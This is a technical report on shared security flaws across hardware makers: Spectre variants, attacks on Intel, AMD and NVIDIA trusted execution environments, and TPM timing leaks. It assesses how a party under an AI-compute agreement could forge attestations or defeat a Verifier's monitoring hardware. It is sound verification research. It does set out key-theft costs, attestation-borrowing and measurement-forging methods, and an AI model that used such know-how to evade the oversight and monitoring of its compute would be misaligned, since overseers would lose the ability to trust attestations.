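A month earlier, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT had published an attack called TONTOU, which exploits the short gap between a processor cleaning its predictor and next using it. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that they triggered wrong predictions on two Intel and two AMD designs. AMD's defence left a gap of only two instructions, which they still exploited. The gap exists because no maker can clean a predictor and use it at the same instant, so the cause is again an approach that both companies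 took.

### RISC-V and the home supplier

RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company can use without buying a licence. This appeals to governments that don't want to depend on foreign processors, and many people expected the new chips to be too simple to be vulnerable to Spectre. In *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon*, Gerlach, Bognar and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation on all three commercially available RISC-V processors that execute instructions out of order: the P550 from the American company SiFive, and the C910 and C920 from T-Head, the chip unit of China's Alibaba.

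SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that both companies' processors were vulnerable to all four Spectre variants in the table above, and that researchers read the operating system's memory on the C910 at 338 bytes per second. Most of the defences added to software for Intel and Arm processors since 2018 were missing. The RISC-V instruction set also has no dedicated instruction for stopping speculation. This gap in the companies' common standard makes Spectre harder for both to fix, though the flaw didn't come from RISC-V, since Intel and Arm processors have it too.

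*Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025), from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, measured the overlap in a related class of flaws by adapting an existing set of tests for Intel processors to the T-Head C910 and two SiFive designs. Of the weaknesses covered, 65.9% were present in all three processors and 6.8% in none. Since 93.2% were present in at least one, at least 71% (65.9 / 93.2) of the weaknesses in any one of these chips also appear in the other company's. These weaknesses are timing differences, not finished attacks. Because the tests came from research on Intel, they also favour general weaknesses over ones peculiar to T-Head or SiFive.

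Under an agreement between rival states, each side might insist on security chips from its own industry. This would help protect against a backdoor that the other side's government orders its suppliers to install, but it would offer little protection against a weakness that both industries introduced by solving the same engineering problem in the same way. If an American AI server used a SiFive processor and the monitoring device beside it used a T-Head one, the pair should be considered no more independent with respect to Spectre than Intel and AMD processors are. A Prover could buy both chips on the open market and practise attacking them.

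The pairing is plausible. SiFive introduced a data-centre server in August 2026 and is working with NVIDIA to port CUDA, the standard software for programming NVIDIA's AI chips, according to Lilly's *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform* (2026). *Chinese chipmakers roll out new RISC-V server CPUs for AI demand* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes two new server processors, one from SpacemiT and one from Lanxin Computing.

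Domestic suppliers do reduce the overlap in other kinds of flaw. GhostWrite, which researchers presented in 2024, lets an attacker take full control of a machine with a T-Head C910 or C920 processor. The bug is specific to T-Head and doesn't involve speculation. Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* reports that preventing the attack means disabling about half of the processor's functions. LoongLeak, from August 2026, leaks data between programs through the caches of processors made by Loongson, a Chinese company with its own instruction set. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) says that software can't repair the flaw, although Loongson has fixed it in its 3A6000 model. A Verifier who pairs an American processor with a Chinese one gains some protection against flaws like these, but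 younger suppliers have had less time to find and fix their mistakes.

### From a shared weakness to a working attack

Even if a flaw affects all three makers' processors, one attack may not defeat all three. Most of these flaws only leak data. An attacker can't use Spectre directly to change what a monitoring device records or to stop a power sensor from measuring. But a leak may be enough for the Prover to defeat remote attestation if it exposes the attestation key. Slow leak rates offer little protection. A typical signing key is 32 bytes long, and the Branch Target Reuse attack reads 8 bytes per second, so copying a key would take about four seconds, though finding it in memory takes longer.

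The attacker also has to get code running on the target. *Meltdown* assumes an attacker with an ordinary user's rights and no physical access, and Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* notes that Branch Target Reuse also requires running code locally. A Prover can easily do this on its own AI servers, but on a network tap that runs only firmware signed by someone else, it would first need another flaw to get in.

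Simple monitoring devices may be immune to Spectre, because small, slow processors speculate little or not at all. But WikiChip's list of affected processors includes two embedded designs, Arm's Cortex-R7 and Cortex-R8, which are made for real-time controllers of the kind found in modems and storage drives.

The largest obstacle is that each target requires separate engineering. An attacker needs suitable code in the victim's own software and must know the particular predictor well enough to mislead it. When Canella and colleagues reviewed the literature, only five academic papers had demonstrated Spectre in real-world software. They searched version 5.0 of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for code usable in one variant of the attack and found 315 places, but only 16 were of the most dangerous kind and none of the classic kind that Kocher and colleagues had described. In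 the 2026 attacks, too, the weakness is more widespread than the working exploits. VUSec's complete attack works on Intel, although AMD and Arm share the underlying behaviour. Trujillo and Yan's attack works on AMD's Zen 2, although Intel processors make the same wrong predictions.

How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. Building each attack separately may be too much work for a criminal who wants to hit many machines with little effort. A state that has to defeat two known devices can do the work twice, and it can use published research on one maker's chip to decide where to look on the other. The work may also get easier. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to reverse-engineer the hidden internals of processors, the step that held Canella and colleagues back on AMD and Arm. A reach of 100% is therefore best read as an upper limit on β for this class of flaw,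 with the true value for a well-funded Prover somewhat below it.

### Exposure at the same time

Shared flaws also expose several makers at once. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, reported its Spectre findings to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the public learned of them on 3 January 2018. Several teams found Meltdown independently during the same period. For those seven months, a growing number of people knew of a flaw in all three makers' processors that almost no user could defend against. One team, Kocher and colleagues, informed Intel, AMD, Arm, Qualcomm and other processor makers, and contacted Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google.

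The true exposure window may be longer at both ends. *Transient execution CPU vulnerability*, an encyclopedia article, cites reports that nearly all Intel processors since 1995 were vulnerable. Nobody can rule out that an intelligence agency noticed earlier. The exposure also continued after disclosure. Canella and colleagues found that the number of Spectre fixes in the Linux kernel was still rising a year later. Developers had also reversed 13 of them, apparently because they were unsure what needed fixing.

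More recent windows have been shorter. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports that AMD and Intel learned of TONTOU on 5 February 2026, about six months before publication. AMD then released a fix, while Intel told the researchers that it planned no further defences because exploitation in practice depends on too many factors. A Prover who needs an Intel and an AMD device to be vulnerable at the same time would lose the opportunity once AMD's customers install the fix.

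Attestation weakens this protection because a stolen key remains useful after the repair. A Prover that copies one device's key in the spring and the other's in the summer can forge statements from both, even if the devices were never vulnerable at the same time, until the manufacturer or the Verifier stops accepting those keys.

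## Broken enclaves and forged attestations on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware

Spectre and its successors leak whatever data they can reach, which may include an attestation key. Other researchers have directly attacked TEEs, the protected areas of processors, and several were able to forge attestations. The TEEs they attacked come from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Intel sells two kinds. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a small part of one program, called an enclave, while Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. NVIDIA's TEE is for AI chips.

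### Foreshadow

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker who controlled a machine's operating system could read the entire contents of an SGX enclave. The attack, a close relative of Meltdown, didn't require physical access or a bug in the enclave's program.

SGX kept its attestation key in one such enclave, which Intel had written to sign statements for all the others. The researchers copied the key and used it to persuade a remote party that code was running in a genuine enclave when it was running unprotected and under their control. Because a privacy feature of SGX prevented anyone from tracing a statement to the machine that had signed it, a single compromised machine cast doubt on the statements of all the others. A Verifier would want attestations that identify the chip, even if ordinary customers prefer anonymity.

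Intel then found two variants that exposed the memory of the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart) and other customers' virtual machines on the same server. One root cause therefore defeated several protections, and a Verifier who relied on two of them in the same processor could have lost both.

Foreshadow affected only Intel processors. For the SGX attack this means little, since no other company sold SGX. The variants are better evidence that the flaw was limited to Intel, because AMD and Arm processors also separate programs from the operating system, and the underlying leak worked on neither in Canella and colleagues' tests. Intel's Atom processors with SGX were also unaffected. Intel issued microcode updates, and makers of operating systems and hypervisors had to change their software too. After updating, operators still couldn't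 tell whether anyone had already copied a key, because the attack leaves no traces in ordinary logs.

### The same compromise in memory encryption

Data is hardest to reach while it stays inside the processor chip. Most of it has to spend time in main memory, on separate modules that anyone with physical access can unplug, so a TEE encrypts data before it leaves the chip.

The first version of SGX, made for personal computers, encrypted data differently on every write and let the processor detect when someone had put old data back. It protected only a few hundred megabytes, whereas a server may need to protect terabytes. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that this stronger method can't cover that much memory without serious performance penalties.

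Intel and AMD both switched to deterministic encryption for their servers, which means the same data at the same memory address produces the same encrypted text as long as the key stays the same. An observer can't read the text directly, but can recognise repeats, learn what some of them stand for, and build up a dictionary. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls deterministic encryption a major root cause of the attacks that followed.

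Both companies wanted to encrypt a great deal of memory with little overhead and made the same trade-off, which was not a mistake in the usual sense. A shared design choice links their vulnerabilities, as speculative execution did in Spectre.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this compromise within about a month. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, and assume that the attacker also controls the server's software.

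The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered SGX attestation keys by recording the encrypted memory traffic of Intel servers that use DDR4, the older of the two memory types now in use. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took less than 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment.

Battering RAM interfered with the memory instead of only reading it, and worked against both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work, says the module costs under 50 euros. The attack bypassed software fixes that Intel and AMD had issued for an earlier attack by the same team. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap researchers described the two attacks as complementary, with WireTap mainly breaking secrecy and Battering RAM mainly breaking integrity.

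Both attacks worked only on DDR4, so newer servers seemed safe for a few weeks. On 28 October 2025, five of the WireTap researchers and one new colleague published TEE.fail, which extended the approach to DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 processors as affected.

The results differed by manufacturer. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from Intel servers. This key certifies the keys that sign both SGX and TDX attestations. With it, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and forge any SGX or TDX attestation on any processor, including one from another company. The machine from which they took the key was up to date and had Intel's full trust.

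On AMD's newest servers, TEE.fail recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory contents from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide them from someone reading the memory bus. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk says TEE.fail also obtained AMD's attestation keys, but the researchers' own summary mentions only the OpenSSL keys. Someone who steals an OpenSSL key can impersonate the program that owned it but can't sign statements in AMD's name. The same weakness therefore allowed complete forgery of attestations on Intel and theft of secrets on AMD. Whether a Verifier lost both layers of protection depends on what it used each one for.

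Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues brought it below $1,000 with second-hand parts, which matters a great deal for hobbyists and criminals. A state could have paid the old price, so for a state Prover the exposure window probably opened when the servers went on sale.

### NVIDIA's dependence on the processor

Attackers also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, although nobody extracted a key from an NVIDIA chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, explains that the confidential mode of these AI chips requires a server processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. The processor first starts a protected virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver, running inside it, agrees on a secret key with the AI chip. The virtual machine then checks the chip's attestation before the AI program runs.

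NVIDIA protected the link between the processor and the AI chip well. The encryption varies with every message, and counters on both sides expose replayed messages. The processors' memory encryption lacks both properties, yet it is the only encryption protecting what the virtual machine keeps in the server's main memory.

Chuang and colleagues therefore attacked the processor. They could use a forged Intel attestation to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. They satisfied the check on the AI chip by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, which worked because the attestation doesn't tie the chip to a particular virtual machine. Goodin notes that they didn't need to own an NVIDIA chip. They ran two applications this way, one of them an interface to a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation with no protection in place. A Verifier who had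 agreed to a joint test inside such a system could have received signed results from a program that the Prover was free to alter.

NVIDIA's design doesn't tie the AI chip's attestation to the virtual machine using the chip. Fixing this weakness would make attestations harder to borrow, but the virtual machine is supposed to confirm the pairing, and its confirmation can't be trusted once the Prover can forge its attestation. Compromise spreads mainly because the AI chip's attestation depends on the processor's. A Prover who breaks the processor's attestation can therefore defeat the AI chip's too, whereas a flaw in the AI chip wouldn't reveal Intel's keys. This is a problem for a Verifier, because the AI chip is the part it cares about and NVIDIA can't repair Intel's processors.

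Borrowed attestations are a problem beyond NVIDIA. In 2026 a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used on the web. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The team tried seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The protocol proves which software is running but not where. This weakness is in the layer above the hardware, so choosing a different chip maker would probably not avoid it.

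### DDRop

The server versions of these TEEs also gave up freshness, the guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrates an attack that exploits this on DDR5 servers. An interposer built from $159 of parts drops selected writes, so the processor goes on using old data that still decrypts correctly. The attack affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX, though SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited.

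On TDX, the researchers altered the measurement that a virtual machine uses to prove what it started with, and Intel's trusted firmware signed a valid report containing the false measurement. They stole no key, so a Verifier couldn't restore trust by revoking one. Intel recommends a stricter memory mode, cryptographic integrity, for extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop an attacker from tampering with other people's virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own. In an AI agreement, the Prover would be attesting to virtual machines that it runs itself, so the stricter mode wouldn't prevent this forgery.

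The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones only read data from it. The missing freshness check is a different weakness from deterministic encryption, but both result from Intel and AMD's decision to give up the stronger protection in order to encrypt whole servers. Counting DDRop and the three attacks of 2025 as four separate events would therefore exaggerate how often rival makers are compromised together.

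### Flaws that stopped at one maker

Several serious attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP had no Intel counterpart. CacheWarp (2023) made a protected virtual machine lose some recent writes, and Unmitigated Risk lists it as the first software-only attack on SEV-SNP's integrity. The result resembles DDRop's, but CacheWarp exploited how AMD's processors handled their caches. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD used an insecure hash to check the signatures on microcode updates, which let an administrator load malicious microcode. StackWarp (January 2026) exploited an error in how AMD's processors track the stack, the area of memory where a program stores its working data.

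In May 2026, a separate attack extracted the secret seed from which AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Milan, derive their attestation keys. The attack, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), used only software and chained flaws in the chip's security processor and in the circuit that guards its permanently stored secrets. Because each key depends on the seed and the firmware version, someone with the seed can sign as a fully updated machine. Provers could then forge attestations from some Intel and some AMD servers, but through different flaws, so these flaws add nothing to the common-cause fraction. A state that can exploit both still defeats both layers, which is the shared-adversary route.

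Two more attacks on AMD followed in late 2026. Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, reports that both let a malicious host read data inside protected virtual machines, and that Mior can also fake the signed report of which software a machine runs. According to the researchers' page for *SKYFALL*, that attack stems from a shortcut that AMD's processors use to find data in the cache. Skyfall and Foreshadow both recover data left in the same level of cache, including memory that belongs to other virtual machines. But AMD's shortcut and Intel's late permission check are separate flaws in separate circuits, eight years apart.

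Intel has had its own share of such flaws. Unmitigated Risk also lists Downfall (2023), which hit SGX, and TDXdown (2024), which hit TDX.

The attacks that affect only one maker's hardware mostly exploit implementation mistakes, and an attacker needs only control of the server's software to carry them out. The maker can usually repair such mistakes with new microcode or firmware, but this does not make a stolen seed secret again. The attacks that carried over from Intel to AMD exploit a design choice and need brief physical access. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in processors already sold. *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

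A Prover who relies on flaws specific to each maker has to find a new pair whenever the makers issue updates, while the shared weakness stays available as long as the servers are in use. Intel's product plans don't change this. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the company will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX, which uses the same kind of memory encryption.

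### The makers' reply

All three companies answer that physical attacks lie outside what their TEEs are meant to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel gave the same answer about WireTap and Battering RAM, and later about TEE.fail. It told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the total cost of running the servers. NVIDIA replied that physical controls, in addition to controls such as TDX, reduce the risk.

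The reply is partly convincing for a customer of a large cloud provider, which guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its own clients. AMD points out that modern data centres have many layers of security beyond SEV-SNP. The reply is less convincing as an account of what the companies promised. NVIDIA's white paper, dated two months before TEE.fail, lists protection against memory interposers among its goals and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" (Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

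Verification of an AI agreement is close to the worst case for these products, because the Prover owns the building, runs the servers and is the party the Verifier suspects. Some blockchain networks were in a similar position. They let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever the machine was, so each operator was a potential attacker with physical access to the hardware. After WireTap, one such network, Secret Network, stopped accepting new members and kept a list of known machines that it trusted. WireTap recommends this sort of restriction, but a Verifier can't adopt it, because it has to deal with the Provers that exist.

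Most other remedies have the same limitation. Chuang and colleagues suggest that attestation should also prove that a machine is in a secure location. Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services on TDX, has designed a protocol that adds the data-centre operator as a second source of trust alongside the chip maker. Intel has announced a scheme in which platform owners vouch for the machines they control. These measures would reassure a customer who trusts the operator, but in an AI agreement the operator may be the Prover, whose assurance the Verifier cannot rely on.

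Goodin describes a proposal for partial protection in software, which would mix a changing counter into data before encryption so that the ciphertext never repeats. Programmers would have to change how each protected program stores its data, and the counter wouldn't obviously help against DDRop, which discards writes without needing to read them.

A more promising option is for the Verifier to keep a list of approved individual processors and make sure that nobody tampers with them. Chuang and colleagues suggest such a list for machines in physically secure places. In a Prover's data centre, the Verifier would have to establish that security itself, with seals, cameras or inspectors. Attestation would then depend on the monitoring equipment, the reverse of the dependency people usually worry about. A Prover who could defeat the cameras could open the servers unseen.

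### What vulnerability counts leave out

Intel produced both the count of 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 and the further comparison with AMD published in 2026. It decides what to include and, as AMD's competitor, benefits if AMD looks worse. The totals also depend on how hard each company looks for its own flaws and how many it announces. They are useful mainly as evidence that flaws in these products are common at both companies.

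Counts of vulnerability numbers (CVEs) are almost useless for measuring overlap between makers. Foreshadow received three CVEs, although it had one root cause and affected only Intel. Intel says it does not plan to issue any for WireTap and Battering RAM, because it considers the attacks out of scope. A researcher who estimated overlap from Intel's CVE records would therefore count the Intel-only flaw three times and miss the one that Intel shares with AMD. Databases that rely on CVEs will tend to understate β for as long as makers treat shared design weaknesses as features of the product.

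The attacks are easier to compare side by side. "None" under route means that no rival maker fell to the same cause.

| Attack | Makers hit | Route | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Intel | None | Control of the server's software |
| CacheWarp (2023) | AMD | None | Control of the hypervisor |
| Microcode-signature flaw (2025) | AMD | None | Administrator control of the server |
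| WireTap (2025) | Intel | Shared design choice, though shown only on Intel | Physical access and software control |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel, AMD | Shared design choice | Physical access and software control |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel, AMD, NVIDIA | Shared design choice for Intel and AMD, dependency for NVIDIA | Physical access and software control |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD | None | Control of the hypervisor |
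| Theft of the EPYC Milan seed (2026) | AMD | None | Control of the server's software |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel, AMD (less severely) | Shared design choice | Physical access and software control |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD | None | Control of the hypervisor |
| Mior (2026) | AMD | None | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (start-up firmware) |

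## Security chips from different makers, tested side by side

Most reports of broken hardware name the products that an attack defeated but rarely record which products resisted it, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Two teams' tests of TPMs, the chips that hold a computer's attestation keys, are an exception. Each team ran the same tests on several makers' TPMs and published the passes along with the failures.

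Canella and colleagues compared processors in a similar way, but TPMs are closer to what a Verifier would rely on, because their main purpose is to store keys and sign attestations. Several companies build TPMs separately to one public specification, much as Knight and Leveson's students separately wrote programs to one specification. The TPM programmers are professionals, though, and independent laboratories have checked many of the products.

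### Four makers and one timing test

To sign a statement, a TPM combines its secret key with a fresh random number. That number must also stay secret, because an attacker who learns its leading digits for enough signatures can calculate the key. The arithmetic finishes sooner when the number begins with zeros, unless programmers make it take the same time for every number. Cryptographers have known about such timing leaks since the 1990s and have standard ways to prevent them.

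In *TPM-FAIL* (2020), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues timed how long the TPMs in eight computers took to produce signatures with ECDSA, a widely used method based on elliptic curves. Five of the computers had Intel's firmware TPM, which runs on a small separate processor in Intel's chipsets. The other three had dedicated chips from STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton.

| Maker | Signing time | Outcome |
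|---|---|---|
| Intel | Fell in steps as the random number got shorter | Key recovered from about 1,250 signatures in 4 minutes |
| STMicroelectronics | Fell steadily as the random number got shorter | Key recovered from about 40,000 signatures in 80 minutes |
| Infineon | Varied, but with no link to the random number that the team could find | No key recovered |
| Nuvoton | Constant | No key recovered |

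Intel and STMicroelectronics made the same mistake in different code. Intel's signing times formed separate clusters, as they would if the program handled the random number in blocks of four bits and skipped leading blocks of zeros. Signing times on the STMicroelectronics chip followed a steady slope, which suggests that its program works through the number one bit at a time. Intel traced its leak to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library, IPP, and researchers had already reported similar problems in earlier versions. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this kind of repeated mistake if constant-time signing is hard for every team.

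Intel also repeated the mistake within its own TPM. A second signature method, ECSchnorr, leaked as well, and it ran about 1.4 times as fast as ECDSA, which implies separate code. Intel rewarded the researchers for three vulnerabilities but covered them all with one CVE number, CVE-2019-11090. The STMicroelectronics leak has its own, CVE-2019-16863, so the Intel and STMicroelectronics leaks look unrelated in a vulnerability database.

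A Prover could have used these leaks against remote attestation. The researchers measured ECSchnorr through the command that makes a TPM sign an attestation, and about 1,000 signatures were enough to recover the key. The computer's owner can request as many signatures as it likes. Outsiders could attack some machines too. The researchers recovered a VPN server's key from Intel's TPM by connecting to the server repeatedly over a local network for about five hours.

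Moghimi and colleagues told Intel on 1 February 2019, and Intel released updated firmware on 12 November. They told STMicroelectronics on 15 May and confirmed on 12 September that an updated chip no longer leaked. Between 15 May and 12 September, both companies knew of a leak and neither had a confirmed repair. Computers already in use stayed exposed for longer. STMicroelectronics' *ST33TPHF2ESPI, ST33TPHF20SPI, ST33TPHF2EI2C and ST33TPHF20I2C TPM 2.0 security recommendations* (2020) lists three lines of firmware that owners had to upgrade to avoid disclosure of private keys, apparently because of this flaw.

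An attacker working in secret would have had more time than these dates imply. Anyone who thought of the test could have run it on each maker's TPM in turn, as the researchers did, before any company knew of the flaws.

### A wider survey, and the chip that passed

*TPMScan*, a much larger comparison published by Svenda, Dufka and colleagues in 2024, covers 78 firmware versions from six makers, adding AMD and Microsoft to the four above. Some of the machines belonged to a university and a software-testing cluster, and volunteers contributed others. For 45 of the versions, the team gathered at least 1,000 keys and signatures for every elliptic-curve method the TPM supported and recorded how long each one took.

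The survey confirmed the leaks at Intel and STMicroelectronics. It also found leaks in Nuvoton's TPMs, including the firmware version that Moghimi and colleagues had tested, 1.3.2.8. On that version, ECDSA signing takes constant time, but ECSchnorr, ECDAA (a method for anonymous attestation) and key generation do not. Moghimi and colleagues had reported timings for only ECDSA and RSA signatures on the Nuvoton chip. An ECDSA leak had already been reported on a later version, 7.2.0.1, and Svenda and colleagues saw the same pattern in the other methods, though only with one type of key.

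It is less certain that an attacker could use the Nuvoton leaks. Svenda and colleagues show the signing times for version 1.3.2.8 beside those for Intel and STMicroelectronics, and state that such information lets an attacker recover the private key, but they report no key recovered from a Nuvoton TPM. The leak is probably exploitable, because it has the same form as one that Moghimi and colleagues did exploit. However, the leak wouldn't help against a Verifier who accepts only ECDSA attestations from that version.

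In the original test, chips from two of the four makers leaked keys, and a third maker's chips probably could have. Any estimate of β depends on whether that third maker is counted. In the larger survey, Svenda and colleagues reported this type of timing leak at three of the six makers, and none at Infineon, AMD or Microsoft.

Published tests may overstate how often makers fail together. A team that attacks several makers' chips and breaks none has little to publish, and a flaw at two companies makes a better paper than a flaw at one. The TPMScan figures are less affected, since the team set out to survey the whole market and could have published whatever it found. Some bias remains because the team chose to look for timing leaks after TPM-Fail had shown that TPMs had them.

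The survey also found a worse flaw that affected only Intel. Three versions of its firmware TPM set 32 bits of every random number to the same value in ECDSA and ECSchnorr signatures. Svenda and colleagues recovered the key from nine signatures without measuring how long signing took, so an attacker could use signatures made years earlier. Intel removed the flaw in later firmware without announcing it, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fix was deliberate.

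This would cause a particular problem for an AI agreement, because the Verifier collects the Prover's signed attestations and would therefore hold enough material to forge more of them. A Prover caught by one of its own old attestations could claim that the Verifier had forged it.

Intel and Nuvoton chips each had another bias in the random numbers used for ECSchnorr. On one Nuvoton version the first bit was always 1, and on one Intel version the first byte never exceeded 240. Both biases are too small for known attacks to exploit, but they are further evidence that different companies make mistakes in the same step, generating random numbers.

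Svenda and colleagues also criticised the makers for often leaving vulnerable versions out of their security notices and failing to fix every occurrence of a flaw. Nuvoton didn't report the leaks in ECDAA and ECSchnorr, for instance. A Verifier who built a list of acceptable firmware from these notices would have approved TPMs that leaked.

### ROCA

Infineon did well in both timing tests, but in 2017 researchers had found a more serious flaw in its TPMs. An RSA key depends on two large prime numbers that must stay secret. Infineon's cryptographic library chose primes of a special form, which made it practical to calculate the private key from the public one. The attack, called ROCA, required no access to the device because it needed only the public key. According to Svenda and colleagues, Infineon used this method of choosing primes from 2004 to 2017.

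Svenda and colleagues looked for traces of the method in RSA keys from all six makers and found it only in Infineon's older TPMs. ROCA therefore affected only one of the six TPM makers. But other companies built Infineon's chips into their own products, and all of those products inherited the flaw. The most widely reused chip in Janovsky and colleagues' certification records contained the faulty library.

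In the TPM-Fail test, a computer's brand was a poor guide to who made its TPM. One Dell had an Intel TPM and another had one from Nuvoton. A small Intel-branded computer had an Infineon TPM, and a Lenovo laptop had one from STMicroelectronics.

ROCA did less damage to one part of the attestation system, the endorsement key, which a TPM's maker certifies and other parties use to confirm that the TPM is genuine. Makers can generate this key on the chip or load it in the factory. Svenda and colleagues had two endorsement keys from the ROCA-vulnerable range, and neither showed the faulty pattern, which implies that Infineon had generated them outside the chip. An RSA attestation key that the chip generated itself would still have been weak. Loading keys from outside avoided Infineon's bug, but someone could steal the keys before they reached the chip.

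### The reference code

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specification, also publishes reference code, which is working TPM software that makers can copy or adapt. A bug in that code can therefore end up in TPMs from several makers. Two memory-corruption bugs in it, CVE-2023-1017 and CVE-2023-1018, became public in 2023. STMicroelectronics' *STSAFE-TPM assessment of vulnerability VU#782720* states that they pose no security risk in any of the company's TPMs.

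CVE-2025-2884 followed in June 2025. The reference code did not check that a signature method matched the type of key, so a command could make the TPM read beyond the intended part of its memory. An attacker needs an account on the machine, which a Prover has. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the disclosure of flaws that affect many suppliers. Its *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025) lists the status of 92 companies and projects, about four fifths of them as "unknown", usually because they had not replied.

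Intel (2025) confirmed that its firmware TPM had the bug and said that an attacker could use it only for denial of service, meaning to make the TPM stop working. STMicroelectronics' TPMs were unaffected because they do not rely on the reference code (*Inapplicability of TCGVRT0009 to STSAFE-TPM products*, 2025). The security company Rapid7's database entry *Microsoft Windows* (2025) lists Windows updates for the bug from October 2025, which suggests that some Microsoft software contained it.

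| Maker | CERT/CC status for CVE-2025-2884 | Status in other notices |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected | Affected, and stored data could leak |
| Infineon | Affected | |
| Qualcomm | Affected | |
| Microchip | Not affected | |
| Samsung Semiconductor | Not affected | |
| Intel | Unknown | Affected, denial of service only |
| STMicroelectronics | Unknown | Not affected |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Probably affected |
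| Nuvoton | Unknown | |
| NVIDIA | Unknown | |
| Nations Technologies (China) | Unknown | |

Across both columns, four makers had the bug, three did not, and Microsoft probably did. The bug affected more makers than any of the TPM flaws described so far, and the "unknown" entries could raise the count further. Treating those entries as unaffected would have missed Intel.

The same bug had different effects on different TPMs, though. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* warns that an attacker could read sensitive data stored in the TPM. The most an attacker could do to Intel's TPM was shut it down, and a Verifier would notice when the attestations stopped arriving. The firmware TPMs in some recent AMD processors were unaffected. Counting the makers with the bug therefore overstates how many makers' attestations a Prover could have forged with it. None of these companies reported that anyone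 could extract an attestation key.

AMD's notice also gives a rough idea of how long systems were exposed. The company sent the first fixes to computer makers in September 2024 and the last, for some embedded processors, in July 2025, four weeks after the bug became public. Owners then had to wait for an update from their computer's maker.

### Forged attestations from the shared code

Two bugs that became public in August 2026 are more serious for a Verifier because both can lead to forged attestations. They were in every version of the reference code up to 2025. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) traces CVE-2026-6726 to memory that the code reused without erasing it first, so an attacker could get a certificate for a key that the TPM had never protected. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) attributes CVE-2026-6727,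 a timing leak in RSA decryption, to how the code checks the padding around a decrypted message. An attacker can use this leak to read secrets meant only for the TPM, and use those secrets to have a fake attestation key certified.

CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists both AMD and Intel as affected by both bugs. The status of Infineon, Nuvoton, Microsoft and NVIDIA was still "unknown" on 12 August. The attacks require privileged access to the machine, which a Prover who owns it can get. If a Verifier had paired an AMD machine with an Intel one and relied on the firmware TPM in each, the same bug could have compromised both TPMs.

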